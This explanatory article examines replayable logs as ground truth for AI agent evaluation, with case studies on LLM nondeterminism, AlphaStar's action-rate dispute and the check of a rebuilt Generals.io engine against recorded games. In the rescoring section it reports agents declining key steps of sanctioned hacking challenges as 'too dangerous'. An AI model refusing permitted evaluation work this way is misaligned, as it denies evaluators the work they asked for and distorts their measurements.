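# Replayable engine logs as ground truth for evaluating AI agents

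## What a replayable log records and what it is taken to prove

A replayable log records one run of a program in enough detail to reconstruct the run later. Video games have long kept these records so that players can watch old matches. People who evaluate AI agents (programs that repeatedly choose an action and see some result of it) use such logs to determine what an agent did. An agent's own summary of its work can be wrong, and a final score doesn't show how the agent reached it. Evaluators therefore often treat a step-by-step record from the simulated world as ground truth, the standard they check everything else against. How far they should trust it depends on what the log stores and what they want to establish.

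The engine is the program that runs the simulated world. It applies the rules and keeps track of data such as the position of every unit in a strategy game or the balance of every account in a mock banking app. It works in discrete updates called ticks, though some games call them frames, turns or game loops. The engine state is everything the engine holds at a given tick, including data that no agent can see.

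### The update rule

One line describes what an engine does at each tick:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), r(t))

Here s(t) is the engine state at tick t, a(t) is the actions of all the agents at that tick, r(t) is the random draws the engine uses, and f is the rules. The rules are deterministic because all randomness enters through r. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) use a rule of this form to compare ways of acting in an uncertain world. Their simulator takes random numbers as input instead of generating them. They point out that most simulators written as computer programs fit this form once the programmer exposes the calls to the random number generator. A physical rig that someone resets by hand does not readily fit it.

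To replay a run, the engine applies the rule to s(0), a(0) and r(0) to get s(1), then to s(1) and the next inputs to get s(2), and so on to the end. The log usually doesn't need to store each random draw, because a pseudorandom generator computes its whole sequence from a single number, the seed. However, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the same seed gives the same stream only if the program consumes the same draws in the same order. The generator's position in its sequence is therefore part of the engine state, even though no player would think of it as part of the world.

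The method comes from record-and-replay debugging. The survey *Execution replay and debugging* explains that parallel programs can run differently each time on the same input, so a programmer who reruns one to find a bug may not see the bug again. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger that draws a boundary around a group of Linux processes, records every input and every source of nondeterminism, and re-executes the rest.

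### A toy run

In this invented example, an agent starts at position 0 on a line, and its goal is position 4. At every tick it tries to step right, and the engine draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.3, the agent slips and stays where it is. The seed yields the sequence 0.62, 0.17, 0.81, 0.45, 0.09, 0.74.

In run A, the engine takes one number from its random number generator per tick. Run B has the same seed and actions, but its graphics are on, and after the first step a graphics routine takes one number from the same generator to shape a puff of dust. The log doesn't record this because the dust has no effect on the agent.

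| Tick | Action | Draw in run A | Position in run A | Draw in run B | Position in run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0.17 (slip) | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 3 | right | 0.81 | 2 | 0.45 | 3 |
| 4 | right | 0.45 | 3 | 0.09 (slip) | 3 |
| 5 | right | 0.09 (slip) | 3 | 0.74 | 4 |

Both runs leave the same log, which records a start at 0, the seed and five steps right. Re-executing that log without graphics reproduces run A exactly, every time. For run B, the replay is wrong from tick 2 onwards. It stops one step short of the goal, which the agent in run B reached, so the verdict is wrong too.

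At tick 4, both runs have the agent at position 3, so a comparison of positions at that tick alone would pass. But the random number generators are at different points in the sequence, and the runs diverge again at tick 5. State that affects later behaviour but is missing from the log or the comparison is called hidden state. Because of it, a claim of replay fidelity (how closely a replay matches the original) means little without a list of what was compared.

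Simulation researchers know the dust problem well. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, 2026) describes it in agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. Any change in the program's path shifts the position of every later draw, so two scenarios with the same seed are no longer comparable. The paper's remedy is to compute each draw from the identity of the event that needs it, so "the slip at tick 3" always gets the same number, with or without the dust. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes a slot-based scheme for disease models that also keeps the draws aligned, but generates many more numbers than the simulation uses. Runs can also diverge for reasons other than random draws; the driving simulator CARLA can produce different trajectories from identical inputs.

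### Input logs, state logs and event logs

The toy runs produced an input log, which contains the starting state, the seed and the actions. Input logs take up little space. Suppose an engine runs at 20 ticks a second for ten minutes, with a state of one megabyte and ten bytes of actions per tick. The actions come to about 120 kilobytes, while a copy of the state at every tick comes to 12 gigabytes. However, reading the log later requires the engine, and in practice the same version of it, because if f has changed, the old inputs can produce a different history from the one that occurred.

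A state log stores the states themselves. For run B it would read 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, and the dust would not affect it because nothing has to be recomputed. Anyone can read it without the engine. Its disadvantages are that it is large and omits whatever the designers chose not to record. A state log of positions, for example, records nothing about the generator, so restarting run B from tick 4 might not produce tick 5.

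Logs of language-model agents also have a size problem. An agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far at every call, so a log that keeps each request in full grows with the square of the number of calls. If each call adds one message, a log of 100 calls stores 5,050 messages, of which only 100 are distinct. The UK's AI Security Institute, which maintains the widely used evaluation framework Inspect, cut typical agent logs to about a tenth of their size by removing these repeats and compressing the rest.

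An event log is a list of named events, such as a kill, a vote or a payment. For run A it might hold two lines, a slip at tick 2 and a slip at tick 5. Event logs are small and easy to search, and most published statistics about agents probably start from one. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as an event, and mistakes in that decision can be hard to notice. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), agents handled compliance and data-operations cases, and the software around them recorded each decision. When that software could not find an allowed decision in the model's text, it recorded the last label on the task's list, "investigate" or "quarantine". The records do not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model expressed. Ten identical entries could therefore come from a consistent agent or from a parser that failed ten times, which is why the paper refers only to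 "recorded decision agreement".

### Why the model's answers have to go into the log

In the update rule, the agent is outside f. The engine receives a(t) and runs the same way however the agent chose it. When the agent is a short script, an evaluator can rerun the script too, but this usually fails with a large language model.

Sampling is one reason two runs of the same agent can differ. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and a decoder then draws one at random. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent with four options: look up the order (0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask for clarification (0.142) and deny the request (0.019). A draw of 0.50 falls in the first interval, so the agent looks up the order, while a draw of 0.70 falls in the second, so the case goes to a human. The two runs then produce different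 results and continue to diverge. In principle, the solution is the same as for the slipping agent, because the model produces the same text when the weights, context, software and generator state are the same.

Hosted models, which companies run on their own servers and rent out, rarely offer those conditions. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw by making the decoder take the most probable token every time, but the output can still vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, Thinking Machines sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

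This happens because computers round as they add, so the result depends on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends partly on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit is enough to reverse their ranking. Thinking Machines rewrote the server's routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds to do a job that otherwise took 26.

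So the obstacle is cost and control. People who run a model on their own machine can often avoid it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) found that a local model serving one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. Customers of a hosted service mostly lack that option. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes the same dependence on batching in November 2026, and *Causal Agent Replay* notes that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. Providers also change models without changing their names. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) calls running such an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". The practical answer is to store the model's output as an external input, which is how rr treats messages from the operating system.

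### Re-execution, recorded-response replay and rescoring

Three different operations are called replay. The first, re-execution, tests the engine by running it again on the recorded inputs, as in the toy example. If the states match, the log was complete enough and f has not changed, at least for what was compared.

Recorded-response replay reruns the code around the model and supplies stored answers wherever that code would have called the model or a tool. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, a system built on this idea. ActiveGraph keeps an append-only list of events and recomputes the agent's working state from it, so the list serves as both an input log and an event log. It stores each model answer in the list under a hash, a short fingerprint of the complete request. When the replayed code sends a request with the same fingerprint, ActiveGraph returns the stored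 answer instead of calling the model.

ActiveGraph replays a log in two modes. In permissive replay, a request that matches a recorded one gets the stored answer. A request that no longer matches, perhaps because someone edited the prompt, goes to the live model and becomes part of a new run. In strict replay, the code runs again and ActiveGraph compares each new event with the recorded one, raising an error at the first difference. The choice of mode matters because ActiveGraph forbids the surrounding code to read the clock or draw random numbers directly but cannot check this beforehand. Code that reads the clock anyway will pass permissive replay, while strict replay detects the problem and identifies the event.

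Nakajima calls a clean strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible. That is right in the narrow sense the paper specifies, since the guarantee covers an existing log and not a fresh run of the agent. In the paper's demonstration, an investment-research task with 671 events and 103 model calls, two runs produced byte-identical logs. Every model and tool answer in both runs came from stored files, so the match shows only that the surrounding code is deterministic. Replay also does not repeat a tool's effects in the world. For example, a payment is sent only in the original run, and a replay just returns the receipt.

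Serving everything from the record can also defeat the purpose of a test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock, read the dollar amount as a number of shares, and sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. A developer then adds a cap to the trading tool and wants to know whether it would have stopped the sale. If the replay serves the tool's stored answer, the tool's code never runs, and the bad sale reappears with or without the cap. Chronicle instead serves the model's first answer from the record and runs the tool live with the new code. On six incidents of this kind, it distinguished faulty code from repaired code every time, while a replay served entirely from the record marked both versions as failing.

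Full replay in Chronicle showed no divergence in 20 repetitions. This is weak evidence about real agents because, as Chawla and Koul say, the six test agents used a deterministic stand-in for the model. They also note that a stored answer is faithful only if it depended on nothing but the recorded input, so a tool that reads a clock or a database reintroduces hidden state. The method has another limit they name, which is that Chronicle counts the calls to each tool without checking their order across tools, so it misses some reorderings.

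Rescoring applies a checker, the program that turns a run into a verdict, to an existing log without running the agent or the engine again, so it can use only what the log recorded. Inspect has a command for this, documented in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. By default it adds the new scores beside the old ones, so a reader can see where two checkers disagree. Rescoring takes the least computation of the three and is the natural way to correct a faulty checker. It can also show that a score measured something other than its label. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) looked into surprisingly low results on a set of hacking challenges and found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous". The refusals were worded so variously that a search for words like "sorry" missed many of them, so correcting the scores needed a better checker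 than a keyword search.

### Which true state?

The case for calling a log ground truth is strongest when "the true state of the world" means the engine state. A simulated world has no measurement error between a piece's position and the number in memory, because the number is the position. Run B ended at 4, and a state log of it would settle any dispute about that.

It can also mean what the agent observed, which an evaluator often needs to know before judging conduct. If the toy agent's screen lags one tick behind, then after tick 4 of run A the agent is at 3 but its screen shows 2. If it reports that it is at 2, the report is wrong about the engine state but matches all the information the agent had. An evaluator with only the state log might mistake the report for a lie. Hydari and Iqbal make the corresponding distinction for language models between the full state of the system, including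 its databases, files and clocks, and the context, which is the text the model receives on a given call. The remedy is to log the context itself. TRACE, the auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), stores the complete context before each model call and the exact request sent to the provider, so evaluators don't have to guess from an answer what the agent saw. Even then, the log shows only what the model received, not whether it used a given line.

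The last meaning is the target system that the engine represents, such as a real road, a customer's real account, or the live version of a game. If the test runs on the same engine that players use, there may be no difference between engine and target. Otherwise there is one, and replay cannot detect it because replay compares the engine with itself. Suppose the toy world represents a robot on a wet floor, and the real robot slips on half its steps, while the engine makes it slip on three in ten. Run A will still end at position 3 every time it is replayed. Trying many different seeds does not help either, because the average converges on 3.5 steps of progress in five ticks, while the real robot would average 2.5. The error is in f, so every replay repeats it, and only a measurement on the floor would reveal it.

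## StarCraft II replays and the count of AlphaStar's actions

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, each seeing only part of the map. The game can save a match as a small replay file, and researchers have rebuilt hundreds of thousands of matches from such files. In 2019 the files also became evidence in a dispute about AlphaStar, a DeepMind AI agent that had beaten two professional players. People disagreed about whether AlphaStar had won by playing faster than a person can, even though everyone could work from the same replays.

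### From a list of commands to a trajectory

A StarCraft II replay is an input log. It holds each player's commands, the game loop (StarCraft II's name for a tick) at which the player gave them, a seed, and match details such as the map and game version. These inputs are enough to simulate the match again because the game is "almost entirely deterministic" (Kulinski, Waytowich and colleagues, *StarCraftImage*, 2023).

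The replay file does not contain the game's rules. According to *What is in a Replay?*, part of the documentation for the replay reader sc2reader, the file lists the data it depends on, including the current patch and the map, but leaves out the descriptions of units and abilities. In the update rule, the replay supplies a and r, while f and most of the starting state come from the installed game. Recovering the states therefore requires the matching build, the exact version of the program that the players used. Blizzard, the game's publisher, groups its public replay collections by version, and *Replay Data*, a guide to one conversion tool, links to the matching builds.

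The engine then plays the match again while a second program reads the game state from it. Ferenczi, Newbury and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Carefully Structured Compression* (2024). Their tool took 47 seconds to process a game of median length, and the engine accounted for almost 44 of those seconds. Converting the larger of their two collections took about a month and produced a terabyte of compressed states. The tool saved a state only when a player acted, so the data does not record every tick.

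Parsing the file without running the engine takes much less computation. Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022) processed 17,895 tournament replays this way for *SC2EGSET*. They extracted the commands and some readings that the game had saved during play, such as each player's economy about every seven seconds. These readings were enough to train programs that predict the winner. But seven seconds is more than 150 game loops, and Ferenczi and colleagues point out that most of the game's state is missing from the result. For example, a parser can find an order to attack a certain spot but can't determine how the fight went.

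Białecki and colleagues also checked each file's integrity by comparing facts it stores more than once, such as the map name and the number of players. This check detects damaged files, but it would not reveal that someone later ran an intact file under the wrong rules.

### What a patch does to an old replay

Re-executing a replay under the wrong version's rules can change the outcome, as happened with the original StarCraft, released in 1998. *STARDATA* (Lin, Gehring and colleagues, 2017) collected more than 65,000 replays of the game, many from a website that accepted uploads from anyone. These replays, too, store only commands. Blizzard had changed the strength of units over the years, so a battle that a player won in the original match could end in defeat when a newer version re-executed the commands. The replay would still issue the player's original commands, even though the army they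 were meant for had been destroyed. The game then stalled or looped until a player left.

The engine accepts the commands in such a replay without crashing and produces a complete state log of a match that nobody played. Lin and colleagues therefore had to look for indirect signs. They discarded every game from before 25 November 2008, when Blizzard released patch 1.16, but some people had kept playing on older versions after that date. So they added a second test, which removed games whose players spent too little of their resources in the second half. They watched several mismatched games and found that this test would remove most of them. It also removed some real matches between unevenly matched or inexperienced players. A replay could presumably pass both tests if a small rule change altered a few battles without stalling the game.

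The replays take up 5.5 gigabytes, and the extracted states, which the dataset stores in compressed form for every third tick, take up 365.

### Two passes through one match

In *Esports World Model Dataset*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026) load a StarCraft II replay in its matching game build and run it once per player with fog of war on, so the engine withholds whatever that player's units can't see. At every game loop, they store the camera image, the minimap and a list of units with their positions, health and orders. The game runs at 22.4 loops a second, so a ten-minute match gives about 13,400 rows per player.

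A 2026 tournament game shows what the two passes add. At game loop 12,048, the first player orders 28 units to attack a point on the map. Nine loops later, both players' records list the same Archon, a powerful fighting unit, at the same position with 10 health and 350 shield. Only the owner's record includes the Archon's attack orders. The opponent's record omits two of the owner's other units, both Immortals, because fog hides them.

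When an enemy building goes back under fog, the engine may keep a snapshot of its type and position from when the player last saw it. The snapshot can remain after the building is destroyed, so an evaluator who mistook it for a live record would count the building as still standing. It would also be a mistake to assume that players know the full engine state. In 13 games that Ma and colleagues examined, a player could see only about a tenth of the opponent's units at a time.

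For the same 13 games, they matched 5.2 million records of visible enemy units to the owning player's records and compared type, position, health and shield. They leave field-by-field error rates to later audits. This comparison tests one re-execution against another. Testing a re-execution against the match as people played it requires states from the original run, which is harder when someone replaces the engine altogether, as with Generals.io. For StarCraft II, the economy readings in the replay file could serve as a rough check against the original match.

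The dataset also covers Dota 2, a team battle game, and Counter-Strike 2, a team shooter, whose replays are closer to state logs. Ma and colleagues parse a Dota 2 replay directly into a stream of changes to everything in the game world, and they parse player positions and health from Counter-Strike 2 files. They need the game program only to draw the video. But neither game's data has labels for what each player could see.

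Dota 2 replays have 30 ticks a second, and Counter-Strike 2 replays have 64. Matching several players' videos by frame number can misalign them, since Dota 2 views with the same frame number were up to 0.83 seconds apart. In the main Counter-Strike 2 set, each video frame covers four ticks, so a frame identifies a short interval rather than a single state. Ma and colleagues match records by replay tick instead of frame number.

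### AlphaStar's speed

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, and MaNa won a live game against a modified version the same day. DeepMind released the replays of all 11 games. Speed is a large advantage in StarCraft II because a player who controls each unit separately can defeat a larger army. Simple programs had long been able to do this by issuing thousands of commands a minute.

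According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its average reaction time was 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". Five days later, it clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire hot-keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

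Critics focused on those bursts. Aleksi Pietikäinen wrote in an essay, summarised in the forum post *link did alphastar just click faster*, that AlphaStar exceeded 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time. DeepMind had capped the agent at 600 APM over any five seconds. Both figures can be right, because the cap applied to the agent's own actions, while the game's APM counter gives two points for an order with a target, such as a move or an attack. An agent that issues 50 such orders in five seconds is at the cap, and the game shows 1,200 APM. The cap also allowed the agent to issue all 50 in the first second and then wait.

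In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined the players' individual commands. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its five-second peak was 495 APM to his 615. However, MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, when it was moving units, choosing targets and using special abilities.

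An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. In five seconds, a human player switches between two groups of units 30 times to no effect, trains ten units by holding down a key, and gives five attack orders. A program gives 20 attack orders in the same time.

| Rule, scaled to one minute | Human | Program |
|---|---|---|
| The game's APM, with two points for a targeted order | 600 | 480 |
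| The same, without selections that had no effect | 240 | 480 |
| Targeted orders only, one point each | 60 | 240 |

All three rows describe the same ten seconds' worth of commands, five from each player, and the choice of row decides who was faster.

Korzekwa examined 15 replays of professional matches to find out how fast people can act in combat. The players often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350, and one player won with a combat peak of only 215. After setting aside unrelated commands, Korzekwa could not confidently credit any of them with more than 400 to 450. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and it peaked at nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that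 it probably won through speed.

This is good evidence that the averages were misleading, but the threshold for human speed is less certain. Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye when a player was mainly fighting. The analysis tool seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when each measurement covers only five seconds. The sample left out some replays because the current version of the game could no longer open them. The fastest human bursts mixed combat orders with production orders, so they were the hardest to classify.

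### What counts as one action

Korzekwa had expected the comparison to be easy because the replay contains every command and the engine shows what each one led to. But orders that needed precision were hard to separate from routine ones and pointless clicking. Nobody disputed which commands AlphaStar had given or when. But replays don't record which commands are meaningful, so each side had to define that for itself, and the different definitions led to opposite conclusions.

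"Effective" APM, which leaves out redundant commands, is only a partial remedy. Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, a page on a wiki that players maintain, calls the idea behind it "a strong assumption". When the connection lags, for example, repeating a command makes the game more likely to carry it out, so the repeat is sensible even if the first command arrives and makes it redundant. Even a perfect filter for redundancy would count a precise click on one soldier in a crowd the same as a key press. The click is much harder for a person, but AlphaStar didn't have to aim a mouse because it gave its commands directly as coordinates and unit identifiers.

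### The whole map or one screen

People also argued about what AlphaStar could see. In the ten games it won, it received a list of all units not hidden by fog of war, anywhere on the map, while a human player sees detail only where the camera points. The fog applied to both sides, so re-executing a replay with fog on would show that neither side received information the fog should have hidden. AlphaStar's advantage was that it received all the permitted information at once and spent no actions moving the camera.

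DeepMind replied that AlphaStar switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, a rate similar to the professionals'. It also trained a version that had to move a camera and reported that this version was almost as strong on its internal leaderboard. This is some evidence that the camera mattered little, but the leaderboard compared agents with other agents, and MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in the live game. The prototype had trained for only seven days, which could also explain its loss. Korzekwa suspected that both the camera and the short training contributed.

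### The limits in the *Nature* paper

DeepMind worked out the conditions for the next version beforehand with professional players and Blizzard employees. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches. The new agent had to use a camera and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. It could still do some things that people can't, such as select any set of units anywhere on the map.

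Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, but the measured APM in its online games went much higher:

| Race played | Average, AlphaStar / humans | 99.9th percentile, AlphaStar / humans | Maximum, AlphaStar / humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 260 | 554 / 789 | 755 / 890 |
| Protoss | 205 / 234 | 537 / 907 | 621 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 / 317 | 823 / 1,663 | 1,192 / 4,199 |

The limit ignores duplicates and the game's counter gives some orders double weight, which probably explains much of the difference. Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion between the two counts "non-trivial". The human maximum for Zerg is 70 actions a second, far more than anyone can type. Holding down a key can produce rates this high, and Korzekwa notes that a modified computer can repeat a key more than 100 times a second. AlphaStar's lower maximum is therefore weak evidence that it played at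 human speed. The limit is better evidence, because it restricts how many different actions the agent can take in a short burst.

Within these limits, AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked players. TLO, who advised DeepMind and is an author of the paper, said that its control no longer felt superhuman and that it felt very different from the earlier show match. According to the paper, the 2018 version had no camera restriction and looser limits on how often it could act. In a separate experiment, agents trained under tighter limits became weaker. Agents trained under looser limits also became weaker, perhaps because their training focused on refining small manoeuvres. Strong play evidently did not require the 2018 agent's speed, but these results do not show whether that agent would have beaten MaNa without it.

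AlphaStar was meant to play online anonymously, but some opponents recognised it from their replays. The accounts they suspected never used control groups, the hot-keys that select a set of units, and Korzekwa knew of no high-level player who didn't use them. Anyone can check a list of commands for control groups without deciding which actions are meaningful. DeepMind stopped one round of testing early because its agent's identity had leaked after 50 games.

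## Generals.io: testing a rebuilt engine against 10,000 recorded games

StarCraft II researchers replay matches in the publisher's own program, but people who train agents often need something much faster, so they write a copy of the game. They then have to show that the copy follows the same rules, or the agent will learn the wrong ones. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested their copy of the online strategy game by feeding it the moves from 10,000 recorded games. After every turn, they compared each cell of the board with the original engine's output.

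In the two-player version of Generals.io, each player starts with one cell, called the general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. On each turn, a player can move units from one cell to a neighbouring one, taking either half of them or all but one. Opposing units cancel one for one, and the first player to capture the other's general wins. Generals and captured castles produce one unit every second turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. Fog hides everything except a player's own cells and the cells around them.

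The live game runs at two turns a second. Matej Straka's earlier copy ran at about 3,500, which was too slow for an agent to learn from wins and losses alone, according to Straka's walkthrough, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. The new copy reaches 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor by running 262,144 games at once.

### The comparison

A Generals.io replay is an input log that stores the starting board, every move with its turn number, and any resignation. To get reference boards, Straka and colleagues ran the website's JavaScript replay viewer offline on the replay files and saved the board after every turn. They then ran the same moves through their rebuilt engine.

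A game passed if the owner and number of units matched in every cell after every turn, the copy accepted every recorded move, and the game ended as recorded. If the recorded game ended in a capture, the copy had to produce the same winner on the same turn. If it ended in a resignation, the copy must not have ended the game earlier.

All 10,000 games passed, with 6,306,208 moves over 3,884,961 turns. A capture ended 6,236 of them and a resignation ended the other 3,764. The only difference came after the winning capture, when the game's engine still adds that turn's new units but the rebuilt engine has already stopped. The check takes about 15 minutes on a laptop.

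An invented example shows why it helps to compare every cell. Blue has eight units on a cell and moves seven of them to an empty cell. On the same turn, Red sends nine units onto the cell Blue is leaving. If the engine processes Red's move first, Red destroys all eight Blue units and keeps one of its own. If it processes Blue's move first, seven Blue units reach the empty cell, and Red fights only the one left behind and keeps eight.

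Generals.io has used both orders. Its changelog, *Version History*, shows that early versions alternated priority between players, while an April 2025 update gave priority to the chasing army. A copy with the old rule would sometimes leave seven extra Blue units on the board, and the comparison would detect them on that turn. Checking only the final winner could easily miss them, because the stronger player might win either way.

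### A replay viewer as the reference

Like the StarCraft II check on enemy units, this test compares one re-execution with another. The website's replay program may differ from the server that ran the live games. *Version History* lists several fixes for replays that had diverged from the original game, and one entry from April 2025 reads "All replay desync bugs fixed?"

The recorded moves provide some independent evidence about the live games. Players chose them while looking at the live board, so if the copy's board were badly wrong, someone would soon move units from a cell they did not own in the copy. This never happened in 6.3 million moves. Its absence is weaker evidence against small errors, such as one extra unit in a large army.

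Another approach is to run the copy beside the live game. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026) describes a service that does this for a card game, automatically comparing the two programs at each step. It replaced a slow, error-prone process of repeating actions by hand in both programs and looking for differences. Comparing against the live game removes the doubt about the replay viewer, but it requires playing new games, whereas Generals.io already had a large archive.

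Straka and colleagues also replayed 1,000 free-for-all games with up to nine players and 1,000 games between teams of two, and all of them matched. In these games, a player can leave while others continue, and the server later hands over that player's land. The test applied both events as the server had recorded them, so it checks what happens on the board after a player leaves, but not whether the rebuilt engine would hand over the land at the right time on its own.

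### Why Generals.io is an easy case

Generals.io uses randomness only to create the map and place the generals, and the replay stores both. After that, each state depends only on the previous state and the players' actions, so the test needs no seed and has no random number generator to keep in sync.

The state is also small and made of whole numbers. A board has at most 529 cells, each with an owner and a unit count, and the game resolves battles by subtraction. This avoids the rounding errors that can occur when a driving simulator such as CARLA calculates how a car moves. The comparison covered nearly all the state that affects the next turn.

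### Situations outside the sample

With no failures in 10,000 randomly chosen games, the failure rate among games of the same kind is very likely below about 3 in 10,000. The sample is also large enough to include rare events, such as ties that the main move-order rules leave unresolved and the game settles with its old priority system. *Version History* estimates that this happens once in 10,000 moves. If so, the sample contains roughly 600 such moves.

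But the restriction to "games of the same kind" matters. Straka and colleagues drew the games from the ranked two-player ladder between April and September 2026. They left out games shorter than 50 turns and games from two weekends when the ladder used optional map features. Ranked maps place the generals at least 17 steps apart, so no sampled game could test the openings from the start of the agent's training, when the generals were two to six steps apart.

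The sample also appears to contain no game in which both players captured each other's general on the same turn, because the copy treats this as a draw and every sampled game had a winner. Straka and colleagues instead tested this case on small boards, checking 192 combinations of armies and moves against a separate program. They wrote 145 small-board tests in total, which also cover the rest of the rules.

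*Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), which describes how coding agents build fast copies of existing environments, notes that a strong player reaches states that random or weak play never visits, and that these states may expose errors in the copy. Straka and colleagues address this concern well for ranked play by also replaying the trained agent's own ladder games. All 1,136 games that contained any moves matched exactly.

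The result applies to the rules in force on 20 September 2026. A change like the one to move order would make the copy wrong, just as StarCraft's patches changed the outcomes of old replays. Straka and colleagues would then have to update the copy and repeat the test on new games.

The comparison also didn't test the fog of war, because it checked the full board, while the agent receives only the visible part, converted into numbers for a neural network. Unit tests cover the visibility rules, and the agent used the same conversion in more than a thousand live games. Its success makes a serious error unlikely but doesn't rule out small ones, since an agent can win with slightly wrong inputs.

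### TavernGym and the errors in what the agent sees

Such errors were common in TavernGym, a copy of Hearthstone Battlegrounds that Ma and Wang (2026) describe in *Build, Don't Play*. In Battlegrounds, eight players buy fighters from a random selection and send them into automatic battles, where the fighters attack random targets. The copied version has 978 cards, heroes and other objects, many of which affect one another. AI agents wrote the copy as part of a 20-day project, while a person set goals and ruled on unclear mechanics.

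TavernGym takes all its randomness from one seeded generator, so the same seed and actions reproduce a game bit for bit. This repeatability doesn't make it match the real game. The live game makes its own random draws, which is presumably why Ma and Wang's agents replayed individual turns, battles and shop offers instead of whole games.

Live play exposed the need for 184 fixes across the project:

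| What needed fixing | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Game rules and card behaviour | 35 |
| Card data and rules for shop offers | 11 |
| Conversion of the game state into the agent's input | 73 |
| Program that connects the agent to the live game | 51 |
| Simulated opponents and test games | 14 |

The first two rows are errors in the engine, and a comparison like the one for Generals.io could find many of them. The largest group, with 73 cases, lies outside the engine. In these cases, the simulator and the program connected to the live game represented the same state differently. In one case, the agent sold its entire army in a single turn far more often in live games than in simulation, because the two programs set one input value differently after the player had chosen a trinket, a type of bonus item. The project then added a bit-by-bit comparison of the two programs' outputs.

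Ma and Wang report the errors they found, but not the share of live turns that TavernGym now reproduces, so its accuracy can't be compared directly with the 10,000 matching Generals.io games. The number of errors remaining after 46 corrections to rules and card data is also unknown.

Exact copying also caused a mistake. The researchers tried choosing moves with a search that copied the current game and played out the options. Each copy included the state of the random number generator, so the search played out the same shops and battle results that would occur in the real game. The search seemed to raise the share of first places by 23.6 percentage points, but the gain disappeared when the researchers gave each copy a new random seed.

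Without these checks, matching overall results could have been misleading. At one stage, the agent's results in TavernGym agreed with its live results only because two errors cancelled out. The simulated opponents were too strong late in the game, and the agent's own army grew too quickly in the simulation.

Researchers can avoid some of this by running the original code. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2 by loading the game's compiled program and replacing only the graphics and other presentation code. Their agent won 645 of 866 runs in the released game, against an expected 642.5. This match is reassuring, but errors can cancel out, as they did in TavernGym, so the use of the game's own rules is stronger evidence that the training environment was accurate.

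### From exact replays to "strongest player"

Straka and colleagues ran their Generals.io agent on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. They released the replay of every rated game, so anyone can check what the agent did and who won.

Straka and colleagues also call the agent the strongest player on the ladder. Replays can't establish this directly, because the agent met only 173 accounts while 14,616 players were active, and comparing it with the others means estimating the results of games that nobody played. The website's ratings depend on an unpublished uncertainty value, so they calculated new ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period, after merging accounts they knew belonged to the same player.

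One of their methods was Elo, the system used in chess. Everyone starts at 1,500, and each game changes a player's rating R as follows:

new R = R + K(y − e), with e = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's R − R)/400))

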